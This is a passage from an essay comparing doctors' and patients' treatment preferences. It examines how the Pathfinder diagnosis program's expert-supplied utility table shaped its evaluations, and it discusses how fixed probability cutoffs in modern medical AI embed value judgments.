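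Lay people show a similar difference between roles. Scientific American's *Which Flu Risk Would You Take?* describes an online experiment in which 2,400 people played a patient, a parent, a physician or a medical director. They imagined a flu with a 10 percent chance of killing and a vaccine with a 5 percent chance. People were more likely to take the greater risk, by refusing the vaccine, for themselves than for others, so medical training can't fully explain the difference.

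Outside such experiments, doctors often seem to want less treatment for themselves than they give to patients. *Physicians' views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* (2024) cites an Israeli survey about feeding tubes for people with advanced dementia. A high proportion of the physicians believed the tubes prevent pneumonia and pressure sores, yet over two thirds would not want one themselves. A possible reason is that doctors feel pressure from social norms, the workplace and the patient's family when they treat patients, but not when they decide for themselves.

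In interviews for *Patient and general practitioner attitudes to taking medication to prevent cardiovascular disease*, a few British family doctors said they would take preventive drugs at the same level of risk at which they prescribed them, but most wanted to try hard to change their habits first. One doctor prescribed the drugs to patients with a risk of only 3 percent but would not take any preventive medication.

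A melanoma study provides weak evidence in the other direction. Krammer and Heinzerling (2014), in *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, asked 30 physicians about an intensive therapy with a 1 percent chance of benefit. Two (7 percent) would accept it for themselves, and one (3 percent) would recommend it.

Doctors also disagree with each other about which treatments they would undergo themselves. *Oncologists vary in their willingness to undertake anti-cancer therapies* cites earlier surveys that found considerable disagreement among physicians over particular treatments for lung cancer and for cancers of the urinary and genital organs. A different lymph-node expert might therefore have given Pathfinder quite different utilities, even after the same instruction.

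### Predicting what patients want

The best support for Heckerman's suggestion of a clinician who knows the typical patient is a German study of HIV treatment. In *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, Mühlbacher, Stoll and colleagues (2013) asked 131 physicians to rate the importance of 26 treatment features from 0 to 100, answering as they thought their patients would. Most of the physicians had treated at least 50 people with HIV in the past year. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 218 patients.

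The two averages were within 10 points of each other for 19 of the 26 features. The physicians also correctly predicted that patients choosing between hypothetical therapies would care most that the treatment didn't make the disease obvious to others.

The physicians' large errors all concerned things that matter when a patient's health or treatment changes. Patients gave avoiding drug resistance an average rating of 90, but physicians predicted 60. Physicians also underestimated the importance of keeping other therapies available later (they predicted 62, and patients gave 88), of being able to use the drug alongside other illnesses (56 against 80), and of adjusting the dose to the patient's current health (35 against 60). The physicians seem to have known what bothered patients from day to day but underestimated how much patients worried about the future. Even so, 94 percent of the physicians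 rated their knowledge of patients' preferences as good or very good.

Agreement between averages doesn't show that a doctor can predict what one patient wants. *Mind the gap: Physicians' assessment of patients' importance weights in localized prostate cancer* (Tentori, Pighin and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 20 Italian men who had just learned that they had prostate cancer. Each man rated the importance of eight aspects of treatment, such as its effectiveness, its duration and the risk of permanent erectile dysfunction. His ratings were then estimated by his urologist, who had already met him and recommended a treatment, and by an architect who knew only his age and diagnosis.

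The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two people put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The urologists averaged 0.33 and the architects 0.29. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.33 means that the urologist ranked any two aspects in the same order as the patient about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. In earlier work on prostate cancer, Elstein had proposed 0.8 as the level at which a doctor's judgement could replace the patient's.

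The study included only ten urologists, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage over the architects. But Tentori and colleagues left out cases in which a urologist wasn't sure they remembered the patient, which should have made the urologists look better. Most participants correctly expected a cure to matter most to the patient, but predicting this requires little or no medical training.

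The HIV and prostate results are compatible because the first concerns patients as a group and the second concerns individuals. Pathfinder needed a single table for all its patients, so the HIV study is more relevant to Heckerman's suggestion. An experienced clinician might well have produced a decent table for the average patient, but the prostate study suggests that the clinician could not have reliably adjusted it for each patient without asking them.

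### Which way doctors miss

Most recent comparisons use discrete choice experiments. People choose repeatedly between two hypothetical treatments that differ in several features, and researchers infer from the choices how much weight each feature has. These studies usually compare the treatments doctors would recommend or prescribe with the ones patients would choose for themselves. The weights depend on how widely each feature varies in the questions, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies.

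Two of these experiments concern follicular lymphoma, which usually grows slowly. Thomas, Marsh and colleagues (2024), in *Preferences of patients and physicians in the United States*, surveyed 200 patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment, and 151 physicians. Both groups cared most about the time before the cancer grew again, which accounted for 35.2 percent of the weight in patients' choices and 45.7 percent in physicians'. Patients gave more weight than physicians to how they received and monitored the treatment (28.8 percent versus 9.5 percent). Physicians gave more weight than patients to a dangerous inflammatory reaction to some of the drugs (15.8 percent versus 7.7 percent).

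Gribben, Bachy and colleagues (2025), in *Patient and physician treatment preferences in relapsed/refractory follicular lymphoma*, found a similar pattern among 195 patients and 300 physicians in six countries. Physicians in every country cared most about how long the cancer went without growing. Patients' preferences varied more by country. For a second round of treatment, for example, Brazilian patients cared more about avoiding neurological side effects. Patients' concern with how a treatment was given came partly from one very unpleasant option, a stem cell transplant with a long recovery and a risk of serious complications. When the researchers removed the transplant from the analysis of third-round treatments, patients gave less weight to how a treatment was given, but physicians still cared about it least of all.

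*Patient and physician preferences for first-line treatment of classical Hodgkin lymphoma* (Bröckelmann, McMullen and colleagues, 2019) is the study closest to Pathfinder's difficult case. It covered 381 patients and 357 physicians in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Patients gave the most weight to survival and to time without progression. Physicians' weights depended on the patient described to them. They gave the same two outcomes the most weight for young men and for young women who didn't want children. For a young woman whose wishes about children they didn't know, they gave infertility more weight than time without progression. For older patients, they gave the most weight to hospital stays caused by side effects.

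Unlike the physicians, a fixed utility table can't adjust to the patient. But when a description left something out, the physicians had to guess, and they guessed that fertility was very important to young women. This cautious assumption would be wrong for a woman who wants the best chance of survival and has no plans for children, which a doctor could learn by asking her one question.

Zhang, He and colleagues conclude from their review of cancer treatments that patients care more about benefits and physicians more about side effects. The evidence is better for the claim about physicians. Where the two groups ranked a side effect differently, physicians ranked it higher in 25 of 38 cases. Where they ranked a health benefit differently, patients ranked it higher in 11 of 20, hardly more than expected by chance. But in Krammer and Heinzerling's melanoma study, which the review includes, 83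 percent of physicians and only 56 percent of patients preferred 16 weeks of life with moderate side effects to 8 weeks with mild ones.

Asking about several sizes of benefit shows more clearly how doctors' and patients' preferences compare than asking about one. Zhang, He and colleagues include two studies that did this. Vaz-Luis (2017) asked 175 physicians and 456 patients with breast cancer whether six months of chemotherapy would be worthwhile for different gains in survival. Pacchiana (2017) asked 37 physicians and 92 patients with lung cancer whether they would want maintenance therapy, which continues after the main treatment. The table gives the share who said yes.

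| Gain in survival | Breast cancer: physicians | Breast cancer: patients | Lung cancer: physicians | Lung cancer: patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 18% | 42% | 14% | 46% |
| 2 months | 37% | 57% | not asked | not asked |
| 3 months | not asked | not asked | 62% | 61% |
| 6 months | 86% | 79% | 89% | 76% |
| 12 months | 97% | 93% | 100% | 88% |

Patients were much more willing than physicians to accept treatment for one extra month of life, but slightly less willing to accept it for an extra year. Most physicians began to accept treatment at a gain of between one and six months, while more of the patients would accept it for almost no gain or refuse it even for a large one. Gandhi's 2011 study found the same pattern for five further years of a hormone-blocking drug after breast cancer. Among 40 physicians, 82.5 percent required a survival gain of between 1 and 5 percentage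 points, and none would accept less than 1. Among 153 patients, 26 percent required between 1 and 5 points, 30 percent would accept less than 1, and 17 percent wanted more than 20.

Some of the extreme answers may come from patients who misunderstood the percentages. But if even part of the spread is real, a doctor's answer can be close to the patients' average and still suit few of them. Suppose half of all patients would rate needless chemotherapy at 10,000 micromorts and half at 60,000, and a doctor's table uses the average, 35,000. If missing Hodgkin's disease is rated at 300,000, the table's threshold for treatment is a 10.4 percent probability of disease, while the patients' own thresholds are 3.2 and 16.7 percent. At a probability of 8 percent, following the table means waiting, which adds 14,800 micromorts to the expected loss of each patient in the first half. At 12 percent, it means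 starting treatment, which adds 16,800 for each patient in the second half.

Doctors also tend to underrate how much cost matters to patients. In *Is There Any Difference in Preferences Between Patients and Physicians?*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how 1,784 patients and 168 physicians in China chose diabetes drugs. Monthly cost to the patient carried the most weight in patients' choices (31.6 percent), while physicians cared most about the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Patients would pay 277 yuan (about $39) a month for a drug that also protected the heart. The physicians' choices implied that 864 yuan was a reasonable price.

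The two groups' estimated preferences for heart protection were fairly similar, but an extra 100 yuan a month put patients off nearly four times as much as physicians. The largest group of patients, 31 percent, chose mainly by cost, and there was no comparable group among the physicians. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Patient versus physician preferences for lipid‐lowering drug therapy*, found a comparable gap over convenience. Chinese physicians choosing cholesterol drugs cared most about how far the drug lowered cholesterol, while patients gave much more weight than physicians did to how and how often they took it.

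Doctors' preferences are closest to patients' on the main aim of treatment, and on group averages for conditions they treat often. Doctors tend to give too much weight to the medical risks of treatment and too little to its cost and inconvenience. Most of the colostomy studies suggest that they also underrate permanent changes to the body.

These errors push the figures in Pathfinder's table in different directions. A course of antibiotics mostly involves expense and inconvenience, so a doctor's figure for it is probably too low, though that mistake does patients very little harm. Needless chemotherapy combines serious medical risks with months of hospital visits and possible sterility, so a doctor might rate its overall harm too high or too low. Correcting that figure would require asking patients about this treatment.

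## What the Pathfinder evaluations found, and how far they depend on the expert's utilities

Heckerman and his colleagues evaluated Pathfinder twice, each time scoring a wrong diagnosis by the harm it would do to a patient with Nathwani's utilities. In 1988, Heckerman compared three ways of combining the evidence from a biopsy. In a study published in 1992, he and Nathwani asked whether a more elaborate version of the program had been worth building. Another patient's utilities could have given different results, and the size of the difference depends on how the score works.

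### How to calculate inferential loss

Heckerman and Nathwani called their score the inferential loss. It is the expected utility a patient loses by getting Pathfinder's diagnosis instead of the best diagnosis available from the same evidence. Heckerman and Nathwani calculated it for each biopsy in four steps:

1. A pathologist looks at the tissue and enters its features, and Pathfinder calculates a probability for each disease.
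2. Nathwani reads the same list of features, without looking at the tissue, and gives his own probabilities. These form the gold-standard distribution, which counts as correct.
3. The evaluators apply the expected-utility rule to each set of probabilities, using Nathwani's utility table. This gives Pathfinder's diagnosis, j, and the gold-standard diagnosis, g.
4. They calculate the expected utility of both diagnoses with the gold-standard probabilities, and subtract one from the other.

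If q(i) is the gold-standard probability of disease i, then

inferential loss = Σᵢ q(i) U(i,g) − Σᵢ q(i) U(i,j).

The loss is zero when the two diagnoses are the same. It can't be negative, because g is by definition the best choice under the gold-standard probabilities.

The earlier patient has a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease and a 0.9 probability of mononucleosis. Treating has an expected loss of 18,000 micromorts and waiting has one of 30,000, so the gold-standard diagnosis is Hodgkin's disease. If a program gave Hodgkin's disease a probability of 0.05, which is below the treatment threshold of 0.0625, it would choose mononucleosis, and its inferential loss would be 30,000 − 18,000, or 12,000 micromorts. A program that gave Hodgkin's disease a probability of 0.6 would be much further from the correct probability, but it would choose Hodgkin's disease, so its inferential loss would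 be zero.

The utilities therefore affect the score in two ways. They help determine which diagnosis follows from each set of probabilities, and they set the penalty for a wrong diagnosis.

An expert's opinion can be a better standard for scoring Pathfinder than the patient's true disease, because doctors often establish the true disease with expensive tests or by watching the illness develop, while Pathfinder had only the features that a non-specialist had entered. Non-specialists miss some features and misread others. In a separate study, these mistakes completely hid the difference between two versions of Pathfinder when Heckerman scored them against the true disease. Having experts enter the features didn't help, because they tend to recognize the disease at once and then report mostly the features that confirm it, and every version of the program does well on such a list.

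Using Nathwani's probabilities avoids both problems, but a low inferential loss then means only that the program agrees with Nathwani. The score also assumes that pathologists never overrule Pathfinder's diagnosis and that the patient could otherwise have received the gold-standard diagnosis. Heckerman and Nathwani therefore call the score an approximation of the program's value.

### The 1988 study

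The 1988 study followed up an informal trial. Pathfinder originally used a method the researchers had devised themselves, and they replaced it with Bayes' theorem without telling Nathwani. After several cases he said, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

Heckerman then compared three methods formally. All of them started from the same probabilities, which Nathwani had supplied:

- Simple Bayes applies Bayes' theorem and assumes that the features are independent of each other once the disease is known.
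- The odds-likelihood method also assumes that the features are independent among patients who don't have the disease. With many diseases, this assumption makes the probabilities inconsistent, so the program has to rescale them to add up to 1.
- The naive Dempster–Shafer method was the one the researchers had devised, loosely following a theory of evidence by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. A feature can raise a disease's score but can't lower it, even when the feature rules the disease out.

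Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from those other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, with no diagnosis repeated. He dropped two cases because Nathwani found the lists of features confusing and two of the methods had ruled out every disease. A pathology resident entered the features. Nathwani gave his probabilities for each case, then saw the results of the three methods in random order, rated each from 0 to 10 and gave his probabilities again. Heckerman used the second set of probabilities as the gold standard. He weighted the cases by how common each disease was because the selection favoured rare ones.

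| Method | Average loss including the illness (micromorts) | Loss added by diagnostic error | Nathwani's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold standard | 205,804 | – | – |
| Simple Bayes, highest expected utility | 206,615 | 811 | 8.52 |
| Simple Bayes, most probable disease | 206,635 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood, most probable disease | 206,635 | 831 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer, most probable disease | 216,371 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

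The last row contains a small slip, since the two averages differ by 10,567 rather than 10,587.

Even with the gold-standard diagnosis, the average patient was about as badly off as someone facing a 0.2 chance of immediate death. Heckerman attributes this entire loss to the illness, though strictly it also includes the risk that the best available diagnosis is wrong. For example, the patient with a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease still has an expected loss of 18,000 micromorts from misdiagnosis after the gold-standard diagnosis.

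The errors of simple Bayes were minor compared with the illness, at about 0.4 percent of the total. The naive Dempster–Shafer method was much worse. Heckerman points out that using it instead of simple Bayes was like exposing each patient to an additional 1-in-100 risk of death. The difference was statistically significant at the 0.004 level. The Dempster–Shafer diagnosis matched the gold standard in 12 of the 24 cases, compared with 17 for the other methods.

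Simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method had the same loss, but Nathwani rated simple Bayes more than a point higher. Heckerman suggests that the expert's sensitivity to harmless errors explains this. The ratings can therefore reveal differences that don't appear in the losses, but they can't show whether a patient should care about those differences. Heckerman also warns that the differences in loss may depend heavily on Nathwani's utilities.

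### The 1992 study

The 1992 study compared two versions of Pathfinder. The older version used simple Bayes. The newer one accounted for dependencies between features and took about 40 hours longer to build. Both versions used the second utility table.

The researchers selected more than 100 cases in sequence from Nathwani's referrals but had time for only the first 53. A community pathologist who had recently trained with Nathwani entered the features. She usually continued until neither program recommended any more.

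| | Older version | Newer version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nathwani's average rating (0 to 10) | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Same diagnosis as the gold standard | 47 of 53 cases | 50 of 53 cases |
| Average inferential loss (micromorts) | 340 | 16 |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 1,684 | 104 |

The significance level was 0.007 for the difference in ratings and 0.08 for the difference in losses. At Nathwani's price of $20 per micromort, Heckerman and Nathwani valued the newer version at about $6,000 more per case than the older one.

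The older version was the same program that lost an average of 811 micromorts in the 1988 study. The cases, the weighting and the utility table had all changed since then, so it's unclear how much of the drop to 340 came from the new table. The drop suggests that neither figure is a stable property of the program.

A few biopsies produced the difference between the two versions, according to the case results in Heckerman's 1991 book. The older version had losses in only six cases: 11,358, 3,269, 3,269, 106, 10 and 7 micromorts. The newer version had losses in three: 752, 70 and 7. The older version's three largest losses make up 99 percent of its total, and the largest alone makes up 63 percent. Leaving out the case with the largest loss reduces the average difference from 324 micromorts to 112. Leaving out all three cases makes the older version slightly better, with an average loss of about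 2 micromorts compared with 17 for the newer one.

The simplest explanation for the two losses of exactly 3,269 is that the older version made the same mistake twice and that Nathwani was certain of the correct disease both times. Each loss would then be the difference between two entries in his table. If so, his answers about a single type of error produced more than a third of the older version's total loss.

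The significance test depends on the same three cases. If each loss were equally likely to fall on either version, all three large losses would fall on the older one by chance one time in eight, or 12.5 percent of the time. Including the smaller losses reduces this to about 8 percent, the level Heckerman and Nathwani report.

They also compared the newer version with Nathwani, whose loss was zero in every case by definition, and the test gave a result of 12.5 percent. Because the design couldn't show the program doing better than Nathwani, they called this strong evidence that the program was at least as accurate as he was. That claims too much, because the newer version had only three losses. The probability that all three would fall on the program's side by chance alone is one in eight, or 12.5 percent, whatever their size, so losses of 100,000 micromorts each would have given almost the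 same result.

Nathwani's ratings and the losses often did not match in individual cases. In one case, he gave the older version 1 out of 10 and the newer version 10, but neither had any loss. In another, the older version was rated 8.5 but had a loss of 3,269 micromorts. A program can get the probabilities badly wrong without changing the patient's treatment, but a small error can change the treatment if it moves a probability across a threshold.

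### One person in three roles

Nathwani supplied the program's medical knowledge, the gold-standard probabilities and the utilities. The evaluation therefore measured how well Pathfinder reproduced the diagnoses that followed from his beliefs and preferences. If he overestimated how often a feature appears in Hodgkin's disease, the same mistake could enter both the program and the gold standard, and it wouldn't show up in the score. The same is true of the utilities, because the evaluation used one table to choose both diagnoses and to calculate the utility lost when they differed.

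This arrangement probably favoured the newer version. Nathwani supplied its probabilities later, so they were closer to his opinions at the time of the evaluation. For example, he had originally said that certain clusters of immune cells never appeared in most of the diseases. The 1988 study showed that this was wrong, and he watched for the clusters in his daily work over the following year. Heckerman and Nathwani examined the 12 cases in which the newer version's rating was more than 1.5 points higher, and they attribute the improvement in two of them to what Nathwani had learned. That knowledge would be an advantage even without a more elaborate program.

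Nathwani's probabilities also varied a little from one occasion to the next, which limits how closely a program can be expected to agree with him. In the 1988 study, the diagnoses based on his first set of probabilities had an average loss of 84 micromorts when Heckerman scored them against the second set. That is more than the newer version's 16, although the two studies used different cases and tables.

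If an independent expert had supplied the gold standard, the evaluation would have tested the program's medical knowledge but not the utilities, because an expert's probabilities can't show whether Nathwani's preferences were like a patient's.

### Which changes to the table matter

Many changes to a utility table don't affect the choice of diagnosis. Suppose a new table multiplies every utility by the same positive number a, and then adds an amount b(i) to every entry in disease i's row:

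U′(i,j) = a U(i,j) + b(i).

The expected utility of diagnosis j becomes

EU′(j) = a EU(j) + Σᵢ p(i) b(i).

The last term doesn't contain j, so it is the same for every diagnosis and doesn't change their order. Multiplying by a doesn't change the order either, so the new table leads to the same diagnosis as the old one for every patient.

The amounts b(i) also cancel out of the inferential loss, because it is a difference between two expected utilities. A patient who dreads correctly treated lymphoma more than Nathwani does would have a baseline higher than 205,804 micromorts, but the 811 micromorts that simple Bayes added would stay the same. It is reassuring that the inferential loss doesn't depend on people's utilities for being ill, since these differ a great deal.

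The multiplier a does change the size of the loss. For a patient who thinks every error is twice as bad as Nathwani does, the average losses in the 1992 study would be 680 and 32 micromorts instead of 340 and 16. The older version's average loss would still be about 20 times the newer version's, and the significance level would still be 0.08.

Other changes to the table can alter the diagnosis because they change how bad one error is relative to another. For example, adding the same amount to every entry in one diagnosis's column makes that diagnosis more or less attractive, whichever disease the patient has.

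### Why most diagnoses would have stayed the same

In the 1988 study, using Nathwani's table to choose the diagnosis made almost no difference. Simple Bayes lost 811 micromorts when it chose the diagnosis with the highest expected utility and 831 when it chose the most probable disease.

This comparison is nearly a test of different utilities, because choosing the most probable disease gives the same result as using a table in which every error is equally bad. That table is very different from Nathwani's, but using it to choose the diagnosis left the average patient only 20 micromorts worse off, as measured by Nathwani's utilities.

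The main reason is that the evidence left little doubt about the treatment in most cases. In 20 of the 24, at least 95 percent of the probability fell within one of Nathwani's classes of diseases with the same treatment. If the other 5 percent all fell on one disease outside the class, doctors should treat that disease only if missing it were more than 19 times as bad as treating it needlessly. In the running example, missing Hodgkin's disease is 15 times as bad as needless chemotherapy, so a 5 percent probability isn't enough to justify the chemotherapy.

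Heckerman gives two further reasons. The resident had entered all the important features she saw, which helped to concentrate the probability on one class, and the structure of Nathwani's table meant that an unlikely disease was rarely the best diagnosis. The second reason may not apply to every patient. For the 25-year-old in an earlier example who wasn't worried about late effects, missing Hodgkin's disease was about 74 times as bad as needless chemotherapy, so this patient should start treatment at a 5 percent probability of the disease.

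The size of the inferential loss depends on the utilities even when the diagnosis doesn't. Suppose Nathwani gives Hodgkin's disease a probability of 0.95, and Pathfinder gives mononucleosis a probability of 0.95. Almost any utility table leads to the same two diagnoses. If missing Hodgkin's disease has a disutility of 300,000 micromorts, the loss is 0.95 × 300,000 − 0.05 × 20,000, or 284,000. If the disutility is 200,000, as it was for the 80-year-old in the earlier example, the loss is 189,000. The few large losses that determined the 1992 study's result could also have varied with the patient.

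### A patient who minds chemotherapy more

Patient A is the patient in the running example. Patient B has the same biopsy result, with a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease, and agrees with Patient A about how bad it would be to miss the disease. But Patient B puts the harm of needless chemotherapy at 60,000 micromorts, compared with Patient A's 20,000, perhaps because Patient B strongly wants children.

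Patient B's treatment threshold is 60,000/360,000, or 0.167. The expected losses are:

- Hodgkin's disease (treat now): 0.9 × 60,000 = 54,000
- Mononucleosis (wait): 0.1 × 300,000 = 30,000

Patient B should wait. If the doctors use Patient A's table, they will start chemotherapy and raise Patient B's expected loss by 24,000 micromorts.

An evaluation that used Patient A's table wouldn't detect this loss. If a program reported exactly 0.1, both it and the gold standard would recommend treatment, so the inferential loss would be zero. These figures are invented, but 24,000 micromorts is more than twice the largest loss in the 1992 study. One such patient among the 53 would add about 450 micromorts to the average, more than all the older version's errors did.

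A different utility table can also reverse the ranking of two programs. Suppose the gold-standard probability of Hodgkin's disease is 0.1, and one program reports 0.05 while another reports 0.20. In each row, both programs and the gold standard use the named patient's utility table.

| Utility table | Gold-standard diagnosis | Loss from the program reporting 0.05 | Loss from the program reporting 0.20 |
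| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient A | Hodgkin's disease | 12,000 | 0 |
| Patient B | Mononucleosis | 0 | 24,000 |

An evaluator using Patient A's table would prefer the program that overestimates the probability, but that program would give Patient B the wrong treatment. Neither program is better for everyone, because one tends to miss Hodgkin's disease, the other tends to overtreat, and the patients disagree about which error is worse.

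### How the payback depends on the price of a micromort

Heckerman and Nathwani asked whether the newer version's accuracy justified the extra work. At their combined rate of $400 an hour, the extra 40 hours cost $16,000. The newer version saved an average of 324 micromorts per case, which is worth $6,480 at $20 per micromort. They rounded this to about $6,000 and concluded that the work would pay for itself after three cases. In the book, Heckerman also counted the 60 hours spent on the utility table, which raised the cost to $40,000 and the break-even point to seven cases.

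The next table repeats the calculation for the same saving of 324 micromorts at two lower prices: the $10 that Nathwani gave in 1988 and the $2.43 from Howard's base case.

| Price per micromort | Value of the improvement per case | Cases to repay $16,000 | Cases to repay $40,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | $6,480 | 3 | 7 |
| $10 | $3,240 | 5 | 13 |
| $2.43 | $787 | 21 | 51 |

The prices are in dollars of different years. American consumer prices rose by a little over 40 percent between 1980, when Howard published his figure, and 1988. Adjusting for inflation reduces the 21 cases to about 15.

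The price greatly affects the value per case but hardly affects the decision to build the newer version. According to Heckerman and colleagues, about 200 pathologists were using the commercial program by 1992. Even at the lowest price, the work would have paid for itself if a quarter of them had each used the newer version on about one case.

A more serious problem is that the result depends on a few large losses. Without the case that lost 11,358 micromorts, repaying the $16,000 at Nathwani's price would take eight cases instead of three. Without the three largest losses, the newer version would never repay it, because its average loss would be higher than the older version's.

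The calculation also compares a benefit to patients with a cost to the people who built the program, which is reasonable for judging whether the work was worthwhile for society as a whole. But patients differ in what they would pay to avoid a micromort, so the "$6,000 to the patient" is what the improvement would be worth to someone with Nathwani's utility table and willingness to pay.

### Did anyone vary the utilities?

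The published tests of Pathfinder's sensitivity varied the probabilities. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, a 1990 study that went online much later, Ng and Abramson (2013) added random noise to Nathwani's probabilities and ran the program on 60 classic cases with known diagnoses. With the original probabilities, Pathfinder ranked the correct disease first in 98.3 percent of cases. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 reduced this to 90 percent, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 61 percent.

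A year later, Ng and Abramson corrected this result in a follow-up study. They had originally added noise to every probability, including those of exactly 0 or 1, meaning that a feature never or always appears in a disease. This time they left those probabilities unchanged and added less noise to the ones near 0 or 1. With the same noise setting of 0.1, Pathfinder now ranked the correct disease first in 96.3 percent of cases.

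The follow-up suggests that Pathfinder didn't need very precise probabilities to identify the most likely disease. But neither study used utilities, so neither can show whether patients would have received the right treatment. If noise lowered the probability of Hodgkin's disease from 0.1 to 0.05, Patient A's treatment would change, but mononucleosis would still rank first, so a count of correctly ranked diseases wouldn't change.

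Heckerman and colleagues varied the utilities in the informal work that led them to stop Pathfinder from recommending diagnoses. They don't report how many cases or utility tables they tried, or how much worse off the wrong table would have left a patient.

The sensitivity they found seems to conflict with the 1988 result that the table hardly affected the choice of diagnosis. A likely explanation is that the pathologists in the formal studies had entered nearly every useful feature. In ordinary use, a pathologist might stop after a few features, when several diseases are still possible, and the utilities would then matter more. The 1988 comparison also averaged over a small number of cases, and a low average can hide a large change for one patient.

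More encouragingly, the researchers found in the same informal work that Pathfinder's advice on which feature to examine next was often similar when they replaced Nathwani's table with a very crude one. The crude table gave a utility of 1 if the disease and the diagnosis were both benign or both malignant, and 0 otherwise. The researchers suggest that this advice is less sensitive to the utilities because it also depends on how informative a feature is and how much it costs to observe.

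Patients A and B illustrate another possible reason. Without further tests, the best choice has an expected loss of 18,000 micromorts for Patient A and 30,000 for Patient B. A test that settled the diagnosis would remove these losses. The two patients disagree about chemotherapy, but both should have any such test whose burden to them is less than 18,000 micromorts.

However, the crude table wouldn't work for all advice. It assigns no loss to mistaking syphilis for a viral infection, since both are benign, so it would never recommend examining a feature only to tell them apart. It also assigns the same loss to mistaking a benign disease for a malignant one as to death, so almost any test would seem worth its cost. The advice on which feature to examine next is therefore probably more robust than the advice on when to stop.

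The researchers next planned a randomized trial in several medical centres. According to the summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, they wanted to measure how well the program helped general pathologists recognize and combine features, and to study the pathologists' attitudes to it. The summary includes no plan to study patients' preferences.

The researchers could have tested other utilities without new biopsies, because they already had both Pathfinder's and Nathwani's probabilities for each of the 53 cases. They could have changed a few important entries in the table, such as the harm of needless chemotherapy, and recalculated the losses.

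### Which conclusions survive

The strongest conclusion is that the naive Dempster–Shafer method was a bad choice. Nathwani's rating of 0.03 out of 10 didn't depend on his utilities, and the method's diagnosis differed from the gold standard in half of the cases. Its average loss was about 13 times that of simple Bayes, so moderate changes to his utilities are unlikely to make it the better method. The claim that it exposed patients to an additional 1-in-100 risk of death is less secure, because that figure depends on the harm assigned to each error.

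The newer version's advantage over the older one is also fairly robust to different utilities. Nathwani preferred its probabilities regardless of how a diagnosis would affect the patient. If the diagnoses stayed the same, the older version would have the lower average loss only if the errors behind the three largest losses were about 25 times less serious relative to the other errors. But a different set of utilities could change some of the diagnoses, and the published losses don't show how often. The small number of cases that produced a loss is a stronger reason to doubt the advantage than the use of Nathwani's utilities in place of a typical patient's.

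The size of the advantage is much less certain. If the three errors were half as serious to a patient as they were to Nathwani, the average saving would fall from 324 micromorts to about 156. If the patient also put half his price on a micromort, the improvement would be worth about $1,600 a case instead of $6,000.

Heckerman found that the expected-utility rule adds little to choosing the most probable disease, but that result depends on the utility table and the cases. He warned against applying the finding to other fields of medicine, and the same caution applies to other lymph-node patients. A patient with a very low treatment threshold would benefit from the rule more often than Nathwani would, especially if the pathologist had entered only a few features.

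A low inferential loss also doesn't justify letting Pathfinder choose a patient's treatment. The newer version's average loss of 16 micromorts means that it rarely chose a diagnosis much worse, by Nathwani's preferences, than the one he would have chosen. Patient B could still lose 24,000 micromorts from a diagnosis on which Nathwani and the program agreed completely.

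## Where doctors' preferences enter the building and testing of medical AI today

Pathfinder's utility table showed which preferences it used, but few medical AI systems today offer anything similar. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) note that explicit modelling of human values has been largely absent from the field's recent successes. Someone's preferences still affect the advice through the cutoff that turns a probability into a label, the penalties for errors in training, the ratings that developers use to tune language models, and the points in doctors' scoring rubrics.

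### The cutoff that turns a probability into a label

A program that reads mammograms may calculate a probability of cancer for each image. Somebody then has to decide which women to call back for further tests, usually a biopsy. The developer can make that decision in advance by building in a cutoff and showing only the result, such as "recall recommended" when the probability is above 70 percent.

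Every cutoff implies a view about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. By the threshold formula used for Hodgkin's disease, a cutoff of t is right for someone who thinks a missed case is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is 49 at a cutoff of 2 percent and 0.43 at 70 percent. The 70 percent cutoff is just an illustration, but it would suit only a woman who thinks a missed cancer is less than half as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Hardly anybody has that preference, even though the number sounds reasonable.

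In 2022, three philosophers and a biomedical engineer argued that building a fixed cutoff into a diagnostic program is ethically problematic. Choosing a cutoff means weighing false alarms against misses, and patients weigh them differently, so no single cutoff is right for everyone. A developer who fixes one overrides some patients' values, and those patients never learn that there was a choice. The four would accept a program that reports the probability and leaves the decision to the clinician and the patient, or one that combines the probability with a profile of the patient's values. The profile would come from a questionnaire like those financial advisers give investors. One item might ask whether the patient would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than risk missing a cancer.

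They also surveyed American patient-advocacy groups. Most respondents worried that a doctor or program might hide uncertainty about their scan, or handle it without considering their preferences. Most accepted some use of AI, but only alongside a human reader.

The main argument for a fixed cutoff is that it is simpler to validate and use. Testers can count the misses and false alarms at that cutoff, and those two rates describe the program's performance for everybody. If patients choose their own cutoffs, the probabilities have to be accurate over the whole range of possible choices, which takes more data to check, and clinicians have a harder job. The four critics of fixed cutoffs concede this and add other difficulties with letting patients choose. The wording of a questionnaire can change the answers, many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis (finding a cancer that would never have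 harmed them), and some patients have no preference, so the program needs a default anyway.

A fixed cutoff can be hard for patients to understand. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, patients had trouble seeing why a tool recommended a mental health referral when the risk of postpartum depression was above 30 percent. That cutoff implies that a missed case is about 2.3 times as bad as a needless referral. This ratio might have been easier to discuss than the percentage.

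The noise in people's answers strengthens the case for a default. In an earlier example, the random error in one answer and the real differences between people each had a standard deviation of 0.15. The average of many patients' answers would then be off by 0.15 for a typical patient, as much as that patient's own single answer, so one quick questionnaire might improve little on a good default. But this supports a default based on patients' answers, which a developer's choice may not resemble, and it is no reason to hide the probability. A program can show both the default and the probability, so that a patient with strong views can choose differently.

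### Penalties for errors in training

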